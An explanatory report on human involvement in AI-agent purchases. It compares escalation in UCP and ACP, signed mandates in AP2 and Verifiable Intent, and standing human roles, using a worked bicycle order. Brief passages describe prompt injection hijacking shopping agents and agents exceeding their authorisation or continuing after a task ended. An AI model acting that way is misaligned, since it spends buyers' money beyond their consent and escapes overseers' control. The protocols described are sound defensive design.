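# Human Involvement in Automated Transactions: Escalation on Failure versus a Standing Human Role

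## Where a person can enter an automated purchase

Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which software agents do some of the work. An agent here is a program built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or a firm, such as searching shops, filling a cart or paying. The idea is older than the current models. AI Engineer's *Agentic commerce*, a reference chapter on the field, describes two early projects. BargainFinder, an Andersen Consulting experiment of June 1995, compared CD prices across online stores and left the buying to the person. A year later Kasbah, a prototype marketplace, negotiated within price limits and deadlines set by its users, who could choose to keep final approval. Designers today face the same question of when a person should come in.

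Agents complete real orders today, though not many. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks a global network of online merchants, reports that agent orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season, but this growth started from a tiny base. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites New York Times figures from the payment company Stripe of $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. Only 20% of the agent orders that Forter saw in the week of 23 November went through a commerce protocol, a published set of messages and rules that lets different companies' systems transact. The rest presumably went through web pages meant for people, so the protocols' written rules about when to bring in a person cover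 a minority of agent orders.

The card payment system is designed for a person who is present to review a cart and click "Buy", according to a commentary from O'Reilly. An agent can pay without that person present, and designers disagree about where in the purchase a person should be involved instead.

### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for a bicycle under $650, delivered by Friday. The agent finds one at $620, and the merchant's checkout then returns two conditions. Somebody must choose a delivery window, and any order over $500 needs a review before it goes through. The bicycle is invented, but both conditions come from a sample message in *Checkout Capability*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) that Google and Shopify developed with several retailers.

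Six parties take part in this order. The buyer pays for the bicycle. The agent searches and fills in the forms. The platform, such as a shopping assistant inside a chat app, is the application that runs the agent and exchanges messages with the merchant's system. The merchant sells the bicycle and is usually the merchant of record, which UCP's *Glossary* defines as the legal entity responsible for the sale, including the financial liability. A payment processor such as Stripe or Adyen moves the money for the merchant, and the card issuer is the bank that gave the buyer the card. UCP's *Core Concepts* adds a credential provider, typically a digital wallet, which holds the card details and issues a token in their place so that the raw card number stays off the platform. One company can fill several of these roles.

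When the order is ready, the merchant requests payment. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, a guide to the card service for federal agencies, divides a card payment into two stages. In authorisation, the merchant's request goes through its processor and the card network to the issuing bank, which approves or refuses it. In clearing and settlement, the banks reconcile the transaction and the funds move. Between the two stages, the merchant captures the payment by submitting the authorised amount for collection, either at once or later.

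"Authorisation" can mean either the bank's approval of a charge or the buyer's permission to buy. AI Engineer distinguishes the two, which matters with agents because a bank can approve a $620 charge for a bicycle that the buyer never agreed to buy.

The issuer may also check that the person paying is the cardholder. 3-D Secure is a protocol that supports this check by having the merchant send the issuer data about an online card payment and the device used. EMVCo's *EMV® 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022) explains that the issuer can prompt the buyer for a one-time passcode, a biometric or some other proof when a payment is riskier. This extra check is called step-up authentication. If the issuer's risk analysis raises no concern, the payment proceeds without a prompt, which the payment company Verifone calls a frictionless flow.

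A step-up prompt confirms that the cardholder is present, but not that a bicycle they are buying is the right size or will arrive by Friday. A buyer who taps "approve" in a banking app may have seen little of the order.

The purchase also continues after payment, because the merchant still has to supply the bicycle. UCP's *Order Capability* provides for a running log of shipping events and a separate list of adjustments, such as refunds, returns, credits, cancellations and disputes, which can come before, during or after delivery. Suppose the bicycle arrives with a bent wheel. The buyer can send it back and ask the merchant for a refund, or go to the card issuer and start a chargeback, a dispute process inside the payment system in which the merchant can respond with its own evidence. Switching off the agent would prevent further purchases but would not undo this one.

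### Four points of entry

Before the agent starts, the buyer can set limits. A limit such as "under $650, by Friday" is loose. It doesn't specify whether delivery charges count toward the $650, whether a used bicycle is acceptable, or what should happen if the shop offers a different model. AI Engineer's longer list of permissions covers allowed items and substitutes, permitted merchants and destinations, the currency, a ceiling per purchase, a cumulative budget and an expiry date. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a companion to UCP for payments, the buyer signs such limits digitally, and the signed record is called a mandate.

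The buyer can also approve the final order. At this point the buyer sees one bicycle, one merchant and one total, and answers yes or no. Engineers call a design human-in-the-loop when the process cannot pass a given point without a person's decision, and final approval is the most familiar such point. Both UCP and AP2 place the approval on a trusted surface, a screen that runs on deterministic code with no AI model. This makes sense because an agent that got the order wrong could also describe it wrongly. AP2 also treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

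A blockage brings the person in at a moment that nobody chose beforehand. For example, the agent may not know whether the buyer is home on Thursday morning, and the merchant's system may accept a delivery window only through its own web page, so the platform sends the buyer a link. A step-up prompt from the bank has much the same effect. The $500 review is harder to classify because the order is complete and only a rule holds it up. The buyer is brought in by a blockage but then approves the order.

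Finally, the buyer can dispute the purchase afterwards. Disputes today often depend on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, but PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* points out that a dispute over an agent's purchase may also depend on what the buyer told the agent, how long the permission lasted, and whether the purchase stayed within it. EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework in 2026 that would let payment companies register a buyer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a transaction. The buyer's evidence in a dispute therefore comes from the earlier steps, and a buyer who signed a limit or approved a total has more of it than one who typed a single sentence into a chat window.

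A person can enter the same order at all four points. The bicycle buyer might set the $650 limit on Monday and get a message about delivery on Tuesday. She might then approve the total on the same screen and complain the week after.

### The buyer, the merchant's staff and the overseer

Besides the buyer, a member of the merchant's staff or an overseer can enter the purchase. The staff member might release an order that the system is holding, find a delivery slot that the website does not list, or issue a refund. The overseer, who works for whoever runs the agent, might stop the agent after noticing that it has tried the same checkout forty times or keeps ordering from a shop outside its instructions.

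AI Engineer assigns each side its own decision, so their powers barely overlap. The buyer's side decides what the agent may purchase and within which limits. The merchant decides which terms it accepts and what it must supply. The agent's operator is accountable for whether the software acts within its authority. For the bicycle, the division is as follows.

| Person | Can settle | Cannot settle |
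|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether this model at $620 is acceptable, and which delivery window suits | Whether the merchant will waive its $500 rule |
| Merchant's staff | Whether to accept the order, and on what terms | Whether the buyer would take a Saturday delivery instead |
| Overseer | Whether the agent is inside its permission, and whether to halt it | Whether the buyer still wants the bicycle |

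Much of the dispute about human involvement arises because writers use the word "human" for different people in this table. In UCP's checkout rules and in AP2, the human is the buyer. In *The Escalation Protocol*, Tian Pan's April 2026 essay on tianpan.co about passing work from agents to people, the human is a support worker who looks up a customer's order and decides whether a return policy allows an exception. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for agents to find and message people, and in its worked case the human is an engineer who approves the restart of a production cluster. That case does not involve a purchase, although the software under repair is called "checkout-service".

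*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft standard, uses "human principal" for a natural person whom a register names as entitled to decide. Its examples include an oncologist and a corporate procurement approver, who both fit the overseer's role reasonably well, but also a customer, the hotel guest who must renew consent before an agent may read a file of room preferences.

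Evidence about one of these people can't be assumed to apply to another. A support worker is on shift, knows the system and is paid to answer. The bicycle buyer may be in a meeting. An overseer may be watching many agents at once and know nothing about bicycles. Their roles are also easy to confuse. The $500 rule, "Orders over $500 require additional verification", sounds like a job for the merchant's fraud team, but UCP classes it as a matter for the buyer to review.

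### The wording of the disagreement

In the April essay, Pan complains that "most teams treat escalation as an error state". Escalation here means passing a decision or a task from software to a person, and these teams take it to mean that the agent has failed and somebody must clean up. Pan wants teams to design it as a normal part of the work, with stated conditions for calling a person, a proper record at the handoff, a screen suited to reviewing, and a way to return the task to the agent afterwards. This would improve escalation considerably, but the person would still wait to be called.

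Two months earlier, in February 2026, Liang and colleagues made a sharper distinction between "human-as-trigger" and "human-as-node". In a human-as-trigger system, people stand outside the system, and an agent that gets stuck has no standard way to find a particular person. In a human-as-node system, a register lists each person's identifier, role, areas of expertise, contact channels and current availability, and agents look people up much as they look up software tools.

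The slogan slightly overstates the design. An agent using A2H still initiates contact with the person, when its confidence is low, when an action is irreversible or when it is stuck in a loop. A "node" in this sense is someone who can be reached, which is different from someone who has the power to step in uninvited. The phrase "standing human role" covers both.

Neither wording has much room for a buyer who decides everything beforehand and then goes away. With that buyer included, there are three positions.

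### Three positions

The first is exception-based escalation. The software takes the purchase as far as it can and brings in a person only when it is blocked or a rule requires one. Supporters point out that many obstacles are trivial. For example, the UCP sample that supplied the bicycle's two conditions also contains a badly formatted phone number, which the platform should correct itself before involving anyone. The buyer hears about the delivery window and the $500 review because software cannot settle them. UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and Stripe are the main examples in shopping, although neither relies on escalation alone. Under UCP, for instance, the buyer must still place the order on a trusted surface unless the AP2 mandate extension is in use.

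With advance authorisation, the person decides at the start. The buyer signs a mandate that sets limits, the agent acts alone within them, and the merchant and the bank check the purchase against the signed mandate. AP2 is the leading specification for this approach. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts an industry working group on these protocols, describes a shopper who names an item and a price limit, and an agent that completes any purchase within the limit "without pulling the shopper back in". A signed record ties the purchase to the permission, and the shopper can revoke any remaining authority. On this view, the agent can buy a $620 bicycle without consulting the buyer again if the mandate covers delivery times as well as price, and the buyer controls the purchase through the mandate's terms.

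Supporters of a standing human role want named people with defined powers who can be reached, or can step in, at any stage. They worry about failures that trigger no exception. In Sato's three cases, an agent goes beyond its authorisation, stalls without telling anyone, or keeps working on a task that has already ended, and the responsible people find out too late. HEM addresses this with a separate controller that the agent cannot override and an ordered list of people to contact if the first does not reply. For the bicycle, that might mean a buyer who can change the order at any point before dispatch, a second household member who may choose the delivery window, and an overseer with the authority to halt the agent whether or not it has reported a problem.

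## Handing over when the automation cannot continue

In UCP, the bicycle order sits in a checkout session, a record on the merchant's system that holds the items, the buyer's details, the total and a status. The merchant's system sets the status, and the platform reads it to determine its next step. UCP requires the merchant's checkout logic to be deterministic, so fixed rules, not an AI model's judgement, determine when a checkout needs the buyer.

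### Six statuses and four severities

A session is `incomplete` while the platform still has something to supply or correct. When nothing is missing, it becomes `ready_for_complete`, and the platform can send the call that places the order. The status is `complete_in_progress` while the merchant processes that call, and `completed` once the order exists. A session that has expired or become invalid is `canceled`. Sessions expire after six hours unless the merchant sets another limit.

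The sixth status, `requires_escalation`, means the merchant needs something from the buyer that the platform can't send through the merchant's API, the interface programs use to exchange data directly. The merchant must attach a web link called `continue_url`, and the platform must use it to pass the session to the buyer.

The merchant's system explains the problem in separate messages. Each error message has one of four severities, which determine how the platform should respond.

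| Severity | Meaning | Platform's response | In the bicycle order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `recoverable` | The platform can solve the problem itself | Correct the data and resubmit | The phone number has the wrong format |
| `requires_buyer_input` | The order is incomplete, and the API can't collect what is missing | Send the buyer to `continue_url` | Somebody must choose a delivery window |
| `requires_buyer_review` | The order is complete, but a rule demands the buyer's authorisation | Send the buyer to `continue_url` | The total is over $500 |
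| `unrecoverable` | There is no session to work on | Start again with other inputs, or send the buyer to `continue_url` | The shop has sold its last bicycle |

Suppose the merchant's first reply contains the bad phone number, the delivery window and the $500 review, as UCP's sample does. Under the sample procedure, the platform first looks for unrecoverable errors and finds none. It then rewrites the phone number and resends it with the bicycle and the address, because an update replaces the entire session. The platform waits for the merchant's new reply and turns to the buyer only when no recoverable errors are left.

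The new reply contains both the delivery window and the review. In the sample procedure for the handoff, the platform labels the order as incomplete if any input is missing, and otherwise as ready for the buyer's final review. A platform that copied this procedure exactly would tell the bicycle buyer about the delivery window but leave her to discover the $500 review on the merchant's page. A developer could easily make the platform mention both.

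The link should reopen the session as the agent left it. The buyer picks Thursday morning, checks the $620 total and places the order on the merchant's page. The session can go to `completed` without further work by the agent, and the merchant must then email her a confirmation.

### Whether a handover is a failure

UCP's vocabulary fits Pan's complaint that teams treat escalation as an error state. The request for a $500 review is a message of type "error", even though the order is complete at that point by UCP's own definition. A team that tracked its error rate would count every such review as an error. The processing order puts the buyer last, which reflects the same view of escalation.

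Besides answering errors, the buyer in UCP places every order herself on a trusted screen, unless the AP2 extension is in use. A $480 bicycle with standard delivery would produce no errors, but the buyer would still have to click to order it. This is compatible with the status `ready_for_complete`, which allows the platform to finish the order by program. The platform includes ordinary code as well as the agent, and that code can show the total and take the buyer's click before it sends the completing call.

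The link can also be used when the checkout does not require escalation. In UCP, as in most internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY an option. Merchants SHOULD supply `continue_url` in every state except `completed` and `canceled`, and platforms MAY send the buyer there at any time. The buyer MAY also return from the trusted screen to the agent, for instance to add a helmet. Outside `requires_escalation`, however, the platform decides whether to show her the link, so these provisions do not give her a right to step in.

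Some handovers happen only because the buyer has to see something, not because anyone has a decision to make. In another UCP sample, a jar of nut butter carries an allergen warning. The platform must show the warning beside the item, with its image, and must not let the buyer dismiss it. A platform that can't do this must send the buyer to the merchant's page.

"Failure state" is therefore a fair description of UCP's error messages but not of the whole purchase, because the click on the trusted screen is routine and only the handovers through error messages are exceptions.

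A more serious objection is that the exceptions come from the merchant. If the agent picks a 58 cm frame for a buyer who needs a 54 cm one, the merchant's system receives a valid order and has no reason to return an error. The trusted screen gives the buyer a chance to notice the mistake. Where AP2 removes that screen, the limits she signed have to exclude the wrong frame in advance.

### What the buyer finds behind the link

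`continue_url` leads to a web page, and UCP defines no role for the merchant's staff in the handover. If none of the delivery windows on the page suits the buyer, she has to find the merchant's support desk herself, and there may be nobody on duty.

Under Shopify's *Embedded Checkout Protocol*, the agent's app loads the merchant's checkout in a window inside the app, so the buyer can finish the order without leaving the chat. The app can take over particular tasks, such as showing the buyer's saved addresses or asking for her fingerprint before it releases the payment details, and the merchant's page handles the rest.

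Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the documentation for its checkout tools for agents, warns developers that the link, `continue_url`, gives access to the buyer's checkout. They should share it only with the buyer, keep it out of their logs and reject it if it doesn't use HTTPS. They shouldn't expect its address to match the one they called, because it can lead to the shop's checkout domain, a myshopify.com address or Shop Pay. A buyer who checks the address may therefore not recognise a genuine link.

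### Bank checks in the newest release

The rules for handing over have changed little since UCP appeared in January 2026. The January text had three severities for declaring "who resolves the error", but it also required merchants to send a message with the severity "escalation", which wasn't one of the three. The April text corrected this mistake and added `unrecoverable`. The current draft keeps April's four severities. The rule about the trusted screen is the same in all three texts.

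The newest dated release in UCP's *Announcements* (2026), v2026-08-25, added 3-D Secure checks to the protocol. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that this was the first release since April and that some existing users have to change their data formats. The merchant attaches the new checks to a session as "Actions", which are outstanding tasks kept separate from the session's error messages.

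Suppose the buyer's bank requires a passcode before it approves the $620. Under UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension*, the merchant should first accept the order, set the status to `complete_in_progress` and attach an Action with a web address. UCP's *Payment 3DS Challenge Action* covers the next steps. The platform opens the address in an isolated window, blocks the rest of the checkout, and closes the window when the page reports that it has finished. That report doesn't show whether the authentication succeeded, so the platform has to request the state of the session from the merchant, and it may repeat the request for up to 30 seconds. If the bank's page fails to load or the buyer closes it, the platform checks the session once and then looks for a fallback, such as `continue_url`.

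So the buyer can enter the purchase here without the status becoming `requires_escalation`. The current UCP draft also moves away from the language of failure by letting an informational message point to an outstanding Action "without reporting failure". The $500 review could work the same way, but it is still sent as an error in the draft.

While an order is in progress, the draft also bars the platform from changing the session, and from trying to cancel as long as a fallback or handoff could still complete the purchase. This protects sales from platforms that give up too early. The draft makes no separate provision for a buyer who changes her mind while the bank is waiting for her passcode, and refusing to enter it may be her most practical way to stop the purchase.

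### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

ACP assumes the buyer is present in the chat. Digital Applied (2026), in an industry guide, says ACP executes the payment inside an AI product, originally ChatGPT. In the first version, from September 2025, a session is either ready or not ready for payment until it is completed or canceled, and there is no equivalent of `requires_escalation`. The buyer presses "Buy", checks the order and confirms the payment in the chat, so the platform can immediately ask her for a missing detail.

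Versions from 2026 add a status for orders that need authentication. The platform runs the 3-D Secure check with the buyer and sends the result in the call that completes the order. In UCP, by contrast, the platform only displays the bank's page and learns the outcome from the merchant.

Stripe's *Agentic commerce under the hood* demonstrates a purchase in which the buyer also stays in the chat. The presenters ask an assistant for a yellow tent and click to buy it, which opens a payment sheet. When they change the shipping details, the assistant passes the change to the seller and the total updates. They then click once more to pay. The assistant issues a Shared Payment Token, which stands in for the card and lets one named seller charge up to a set amount until a set date. The seller never sees the card.

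Digital Applied reports that ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the best-known use of ACP, closed in March 2026, although the protocol continues. In April, Stripe, one of the two companies that wrote ACP, joined Google and Shopify on UCP's Governing Council.

### When every order needs the buyer

In Shopify's implementation, handing over to the buyer is routine rather than exceptional for most partners who send it orders from its product catalogue. Its documentation explains that every reply to these partners' requests to create, read or update a checkout has the status `requires_escalation`. They don't call the completing function, and the buyer finishes on the merchant's page. Partners who can complete an order by API should do so only after the buyer has reviewed the summary and confirmed it.

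Some of Shopify's sample replies combine `requires_escalation` with an empty list of messages, although UCP requires at least one message explaining the handover. The samples may be abbreviated, but a platform that received such a reply in practice could not tell the buyer why it was sending her elsewhere.

*Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform* describes tests on live Shopify shops by CartAI, a developer that sells checkout tools for agents. One session reached `ready_for_complete` with the buyer, shipping and totals filled in and payment methods available. The first attempts to complete it failed because Shopify required the buyer's IP address in a header whose name CartAI couldn't find in the documentation. A tip from the developer forum solved this, but the next attempt returned `requires_escalation`, with the error code `checkout_completion_ineligible`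 and the severity `requires_buyer_review`.

CartAI compared the profiles that several merchants publish for agents and found nothing in them that would have predicted the refusal. It asked whether the merchant, Shopify or CartAI's own profile determined the refusal, and whether a platform could find out before the last call. A later post in the thread repeats the questions and asks if anyone can answer them.

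Shopify's documentation partly answers this. It lists two reasons for `requires_buyer_review`: the buyer hasn't opted in to the sales channel, or the checkout needs some other review that the API can't provide. It also ties an agent's access to how the agent identifies itself. CartAI's refusal probably had more to do with its access rights than with anything in the order.

This weakens one of the main arguments for exception-based escalation, that it saves people's attention for the cases that need it. If most platforms must hand over every order, a `requires_buyer_review` message may mean that the purchase is unusually large or merely that the platform lacks permission to complete purchases, and the buyer can't tell which from the severity. CartAI also learned of this condition only on the final call, although UCP recommends that merchants raise such conditions as early as possible.

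Newer versions of the protocol won't necessarily change this. When Shopify's storefronts adopted the August release, they supported the same capabilities as before.

### The designers' case

Ilya Grigorik, a Distinguished Engineer at Shopify, argues for this design on the company's engineering blog, starting from how much shops vary. He writes that payment options depend on the cart, the buyer and the market, that discounts combine under rules that "can rival the tax code", and that delivery comes in more forms than any specification could list. Handa (2026) makes the same point, that "one protocol cannot force one workflow", in slides on UCP hosted by the web standards body W3C.

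With a handover, the agent does what it can and the buyer does the rest. "No transaction is ever left behind", Grigorik writes. If the protocol required full automation, shops would have to simplify their rules or turn away orders that didn't fit. The published summary of *Tobi Lütke x Ilya Grigorik* (2026), a recorded conversation between Shopify's chief executive and Grigorik, lists escalation to a human as the UCP feature that makes the most possible, because it lets agents "fail open", meaning that a person can complete the sale when the agent can't.

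Grigorik also expects the need for handovers to shrink. "Today's escalation may become tomorrow's API call", he writes, though he adds that some transactions will always need people. The bicycle order contains an example of each. He mentions that UCP's fulfilment extension could later add delivery windows. An agent that knew the buyer's calendar could then choose Thursday morning without asking her. The $500 review would remain, because the merchant wants the buyer's authorisation and a better API can't supply that. UCP already gives the two cases separate severities, which is one of the better features of its design.

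Merchants benefit from the predictability. Google's *Under the Hood* says they keep their own business logic and remain the merchant of record. In Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski argues for fixed rules at checkout. He says an agent's creativity helps when it is looking for an unusual gift, but "creativity can be a liability" during the purchase, when the agent might invent a card number or delivery address. A structured exchange also means the agent doesn't have to read prices from a page designed for people or click through its forms, so ordinary orders should be faster and have fewer mistakes.

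This is a good argument for having a handover, and for letting software fix phone numbers without involving anyone. It is weaker evidence that sales will be completed, because the order is lost unless the buyer opens the link before the session expires, and Grigorik gives no figures for how many buyers do.

There is also little evidence yet about purchases with fewer human steps. In Stripe's talk on agentic commerce, Allison Xu describes five levels of automation, from an agent that fills in forms for a buyer who knows exactly what she wants, to one that buys a dress before the buyer has asked for it. She places most consumer use at the lowest two levels. Her colleague Marvin Duddek reports no material increase in fraud through agents so far. He partly credits the fact that "humans are still in the loop for a lot of these flows", but more automation would remove those human steps.

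### Payments between machines

For some payments, even a rare handover would be a nuisance. Agents need data and the use of other companies' software, often in very small amounts. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) lets a server charge for each request. It builds on status code 402, "Payment Required", from HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. A similar protocol, x402, is named after the same code.

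In Stripe's demonstration, a program asks a weather service for historical data for a New York ZIP code. The server replies with a price of one cent in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a payment address on a blockchain called Tempo. The program pays and repeats the request with the payment information attached. The server verifies the payment and returns the data. Without a payment protocol like this, a person would normally have to sign up with the weather company and get an access key before the program could request data.

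Having a person approve each of these payments would make them too expensive. At $20 an hour, a five-second approval would cost almost three cents, nearly three times the price of the data. Some sellers need to charge even less than one cent per request. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of the blockchain company Alchemy, says that his customers get thousands of calls for a dollar and that most of the current protocols don't support this well.

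None of the speakers wants to remove people altogether. Poncin argues that agents need "a verification moment", when somebody or something checks that the agent did what the user asked. Manik Surtani, chief technology officer of the AAIF, expects people to start by delegating minor payments and thinks it will be a while before he lets an agent pay his taxes. In both accounts, the person's work shifts from individual payments to choosing what to delegate or checking the result.

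A spending limit can then partly replace the approvals used in a shop. MPP also accepts Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, and Kaliski demonstrates their limits with a token that one test merchant can charge for up to $25 within a month. A $25 charge goes through, but when the merchant tries to charge $50, Stripe declines the payment without asking the buyer whether she would accept the higher price.

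## Signing limits in advance

The token in Stripe's demonstration doesn't limit what the seller supplies, so a $25 charge for the wrong item would also go through. AP2's mandates can limit the goods as well as the payment. Once the buyer has signed them, nobody has to contact her unless a check fails or the merchant wants her to confirm something.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2 divides the work among five roles. Four appeared in the bicycle order: the shopping agent, the merchant, the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor. The fifth is the trusted surface, which obtains the buyer's consent before the agent receives a mandate. One company may play several roles, so a chat app could provide both the agent and the trusted surface.

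The trusted surface is the only role that must not use an AI model. *Agent Payments Protocol*, the full documentation for AP2 version 0.2, treats agents as untrusted because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a product listing hijacks an agent's instructions. Whoever checks mandates must also do so with deterministic code. A merchant may let an AI sales agent talk to the buyer's agent, but fixed rules have to determine whether the order fits the buyer's limits.

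A mandate carries the signature of either the buyer or the company that provides her agent. In the first arrangement, a bank or another issuer gives the buyer a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. In the second, the company shows her the mandate on its own screen and then signs with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but merchants must trust every such company to have properly asked for the buyer's approval. AP2 requires these companies to keep the signing key where the agent can't access it.

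There are two types of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the processor, and covers how much the agent may pay and by what means. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits but isn't yet tied to a particular order. A closed mandate authorises one specific order and contains a hash of the checkout, the priced order that the merchant has signed. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so if the order changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the mandate.

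### When the buyer is present

In AP2's "human present" mode, the buyer approves the final order. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then asks the credential provider for the buyer's payment options, picks one and drafts both mandates. On the trusted surface, the buyer sees the $620 bicycle, the shop and the card, and confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The trusted surface signs the two closed mandates and returns them to the agent.

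The agent still needs a payment token, so it sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies the mandate and returns a token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to the same cart. The merchant and the processor then send back signed receipts.

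According to AP2, an ordinary web checkout can often serve the same purpose as the mandates when the buyer is present, because she has seen and approved the final order herself. The mandates matter more when she is away.

### When the buyer leaves

In the "human not present" mode, the buyer signs before the agent has found anything. AP2 requires the agent to state its understanding of what she wants. The agent drafts open mandates containing her limits, and she reviews them on the trusted surface, confirms her identity and leaves. When the agent finds a suitable bicycle, the merchant signs the checkout as before, but this time the agent signs the closed mandates. It must present the closed mandates together with the open ones, because its signature is valid only if the buyer's limits allow the order.

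| Record | Who signs when the buyer is present | Who signs when she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Nobody, since there are none | Trusted surface, with the buyer's consent |
| Closed mandates | Trusted surface, with the buyer's consent | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and processor | Merchant and processor |

The merchant checks the limits on goods and shops. The credential provider checks the limits on payment, as does the card network if it takes part. AP2 has the agent show each party only the limits that party needs. A shop can confirm that it is on the buyer's list without learning which competitors are also on it. It also doesn't need to know that the buyer would pay up to $650, although it might find out if it processes its own payments.

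An open mandate would be valuable to a thief because it fits many possible orders, so AP2 requires it to contain the agent's public key. Only the agent has the matching private key, so somebody who copied the mandate couldn't sign an order under it. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. That is long enough to buy a bicycle that is already in stock, but an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to fall below $100, one of AP2's examples, may need weeks.

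Another rule in AP2 prevents double orders. If the agent sent the order to one shop, heard nothing, and tried another, both shops could accept, and the buyer would own two bicycles, each within her limits. The agent therefore may not present a mandate again until it has a signed receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This means a shop that never replies can hold up the purchase.

This rule depends on the agent, which AP2 otherwise treats as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore requires developers to protect the receipts from the AI model, and suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. Credential providers, networks and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates. Requiring them to do so would be safer, since the agent doesn't control these companies.

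### The bicycle order as an open mandate

The buyer asked for a bicycle under $650 by Friday. Suppose she has narrowed her choice to two models with a 54 cm frame and two shops she trusts. With the constraints in AP2 version 0.2, her request would look roughly like this.

| What the buyer wants | Limit in the mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two models, 54 cm frame | Two acceptable item IDs, quantity one | Merchant |
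| One of two shops | Two allowed merchants, who are also the allowed payees | Merchant and credential provider |
| A price under $650 | Maximum payment of $649.99 | Credential provider |
| Payment from her usual card | One allowed payment instrument | Credential provider |
| Delivery by Friday | None available | Nobody |

The $620 bicycle passes if delivery is free. With a $35 delivery charge it fails, because the limit applies to the whole payment of $655. The phrase "under $650" left open whether delivery counted. Adding a $25 helmet to the order with free delivery would also fail, even though the total would be only $645, because the items in the checkout must match the mandate exactly. After a rejection, the agent can look for another offer within the same limits.

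The delivery date is harder to limit. AP2's "execution date" constraint controls when the payment happens, not when the bicycle arrives. The buyer could forbid payment after Wednesday and hope that two days are enough for delivery, or a developer could define a new constraint for delivery dates. A merchant whose system didn't recognise the new constraint would have to treat it as failed and return the error `unresolved_constraint`. The agent can then bring the buyer back to approve the final order herself, which turns the purchase into a human-present one.

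AP2 also lets a merchant require the buyer to return and confirm the conditions if it is unsure whether it can meet her request, for example when she hasn't named a specific product.

A mandate might not have prevented either of the two interruptions in UCP's sample. The merchant's API still couldn't have accepted a delivery window, and the buyer would have avoided the $500 review only if the merchant accepted her mandate as the authorisation its rule requires. Advance authorisation removes the buyer's routine approval of the order, but merchants have to change their own systems and rules to remove the other interruptions.

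### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification Mastercard developed with Google, has a similar design, with one mode for buyers who confirm the final order and another for buyers who set limits and leave. In its example of the second mode, a buyer asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop.

Verifiable Intent builds its evidence in layers, each signed with a key that the layer before it has endorsed. The first layer, issued by the credential provider and valid for about a year, links the buyer's identity and card to a key on her device. She uses that key to sign the second layer, which lasts about 15 minutes if she is approving a final order, or between 24 hours and 30 days if she is setting limits for an agent. The agent then signs a third layer for the purchase itself, with one part for the merchant and one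 for the payment network. This layer expires after about five minutes, so the agent can have a long period to shop while a completed payment record is of little use to anyone who steals it later.

Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced the project in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. He wrote that the record shows what the buyer authorised and, in more autonomous purchases, lets merchants judge whether they need further confirmation. Mastercard, like Google, therefore lets the merchant ask the buyer to confirm.

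According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, AP2 defines how the parties express and communicate the buyer's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. In practice the two designs overlap considerably, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence, and both designs use the same credential format and tie the buyer's limits to the agent's key.

The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. On 28 April 2026, it announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop both further. A separate group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how people delegate actions to agents in general.

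Google says in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, published with version 0.2, that the transfer will keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The two contributions are a starting point for a FIDO standard, so the constraints and checks in version 0.2 may still change. Common definitions would help buyers, because if each shop expressed delivery deadlines in its own way, most agents would keep running into `unresolved_constraint`.

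### The case for deciding once

A buyer who approves every order has to decide many times, often while doing something else. With a mandate, she decides once, at a time of her choosing, and can consider what she wants before a shop shows her a countdown or a discount. A mandate also allows purchases that can't wait for her approval, as in Google's example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets as soon as they go on sale.

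Signing in advance saves more work when purchases repeat. A mandate under AP2 might allow one order a month for a year, with a total budget of $1,000. Before each order, the company checking the mandate adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent, and approves the order only if the total is at most $1,000. If the agent has spent $900, an order for $120 fails. One signature replaces up to twelve approvals. It also limits total spending, which separate approvals don't do, since someone who approves $90 in November may not remember what she spent in March.

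A budget works only if the running total is accurate. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority* that two simultaneous requests can together exceed the budget if both are checked against the same remaining balance. Their employer, ChainIT, sells a system that sets the money aside before it authorises the payment. AP2 requires the running total but doesn't prescribe a method like this.

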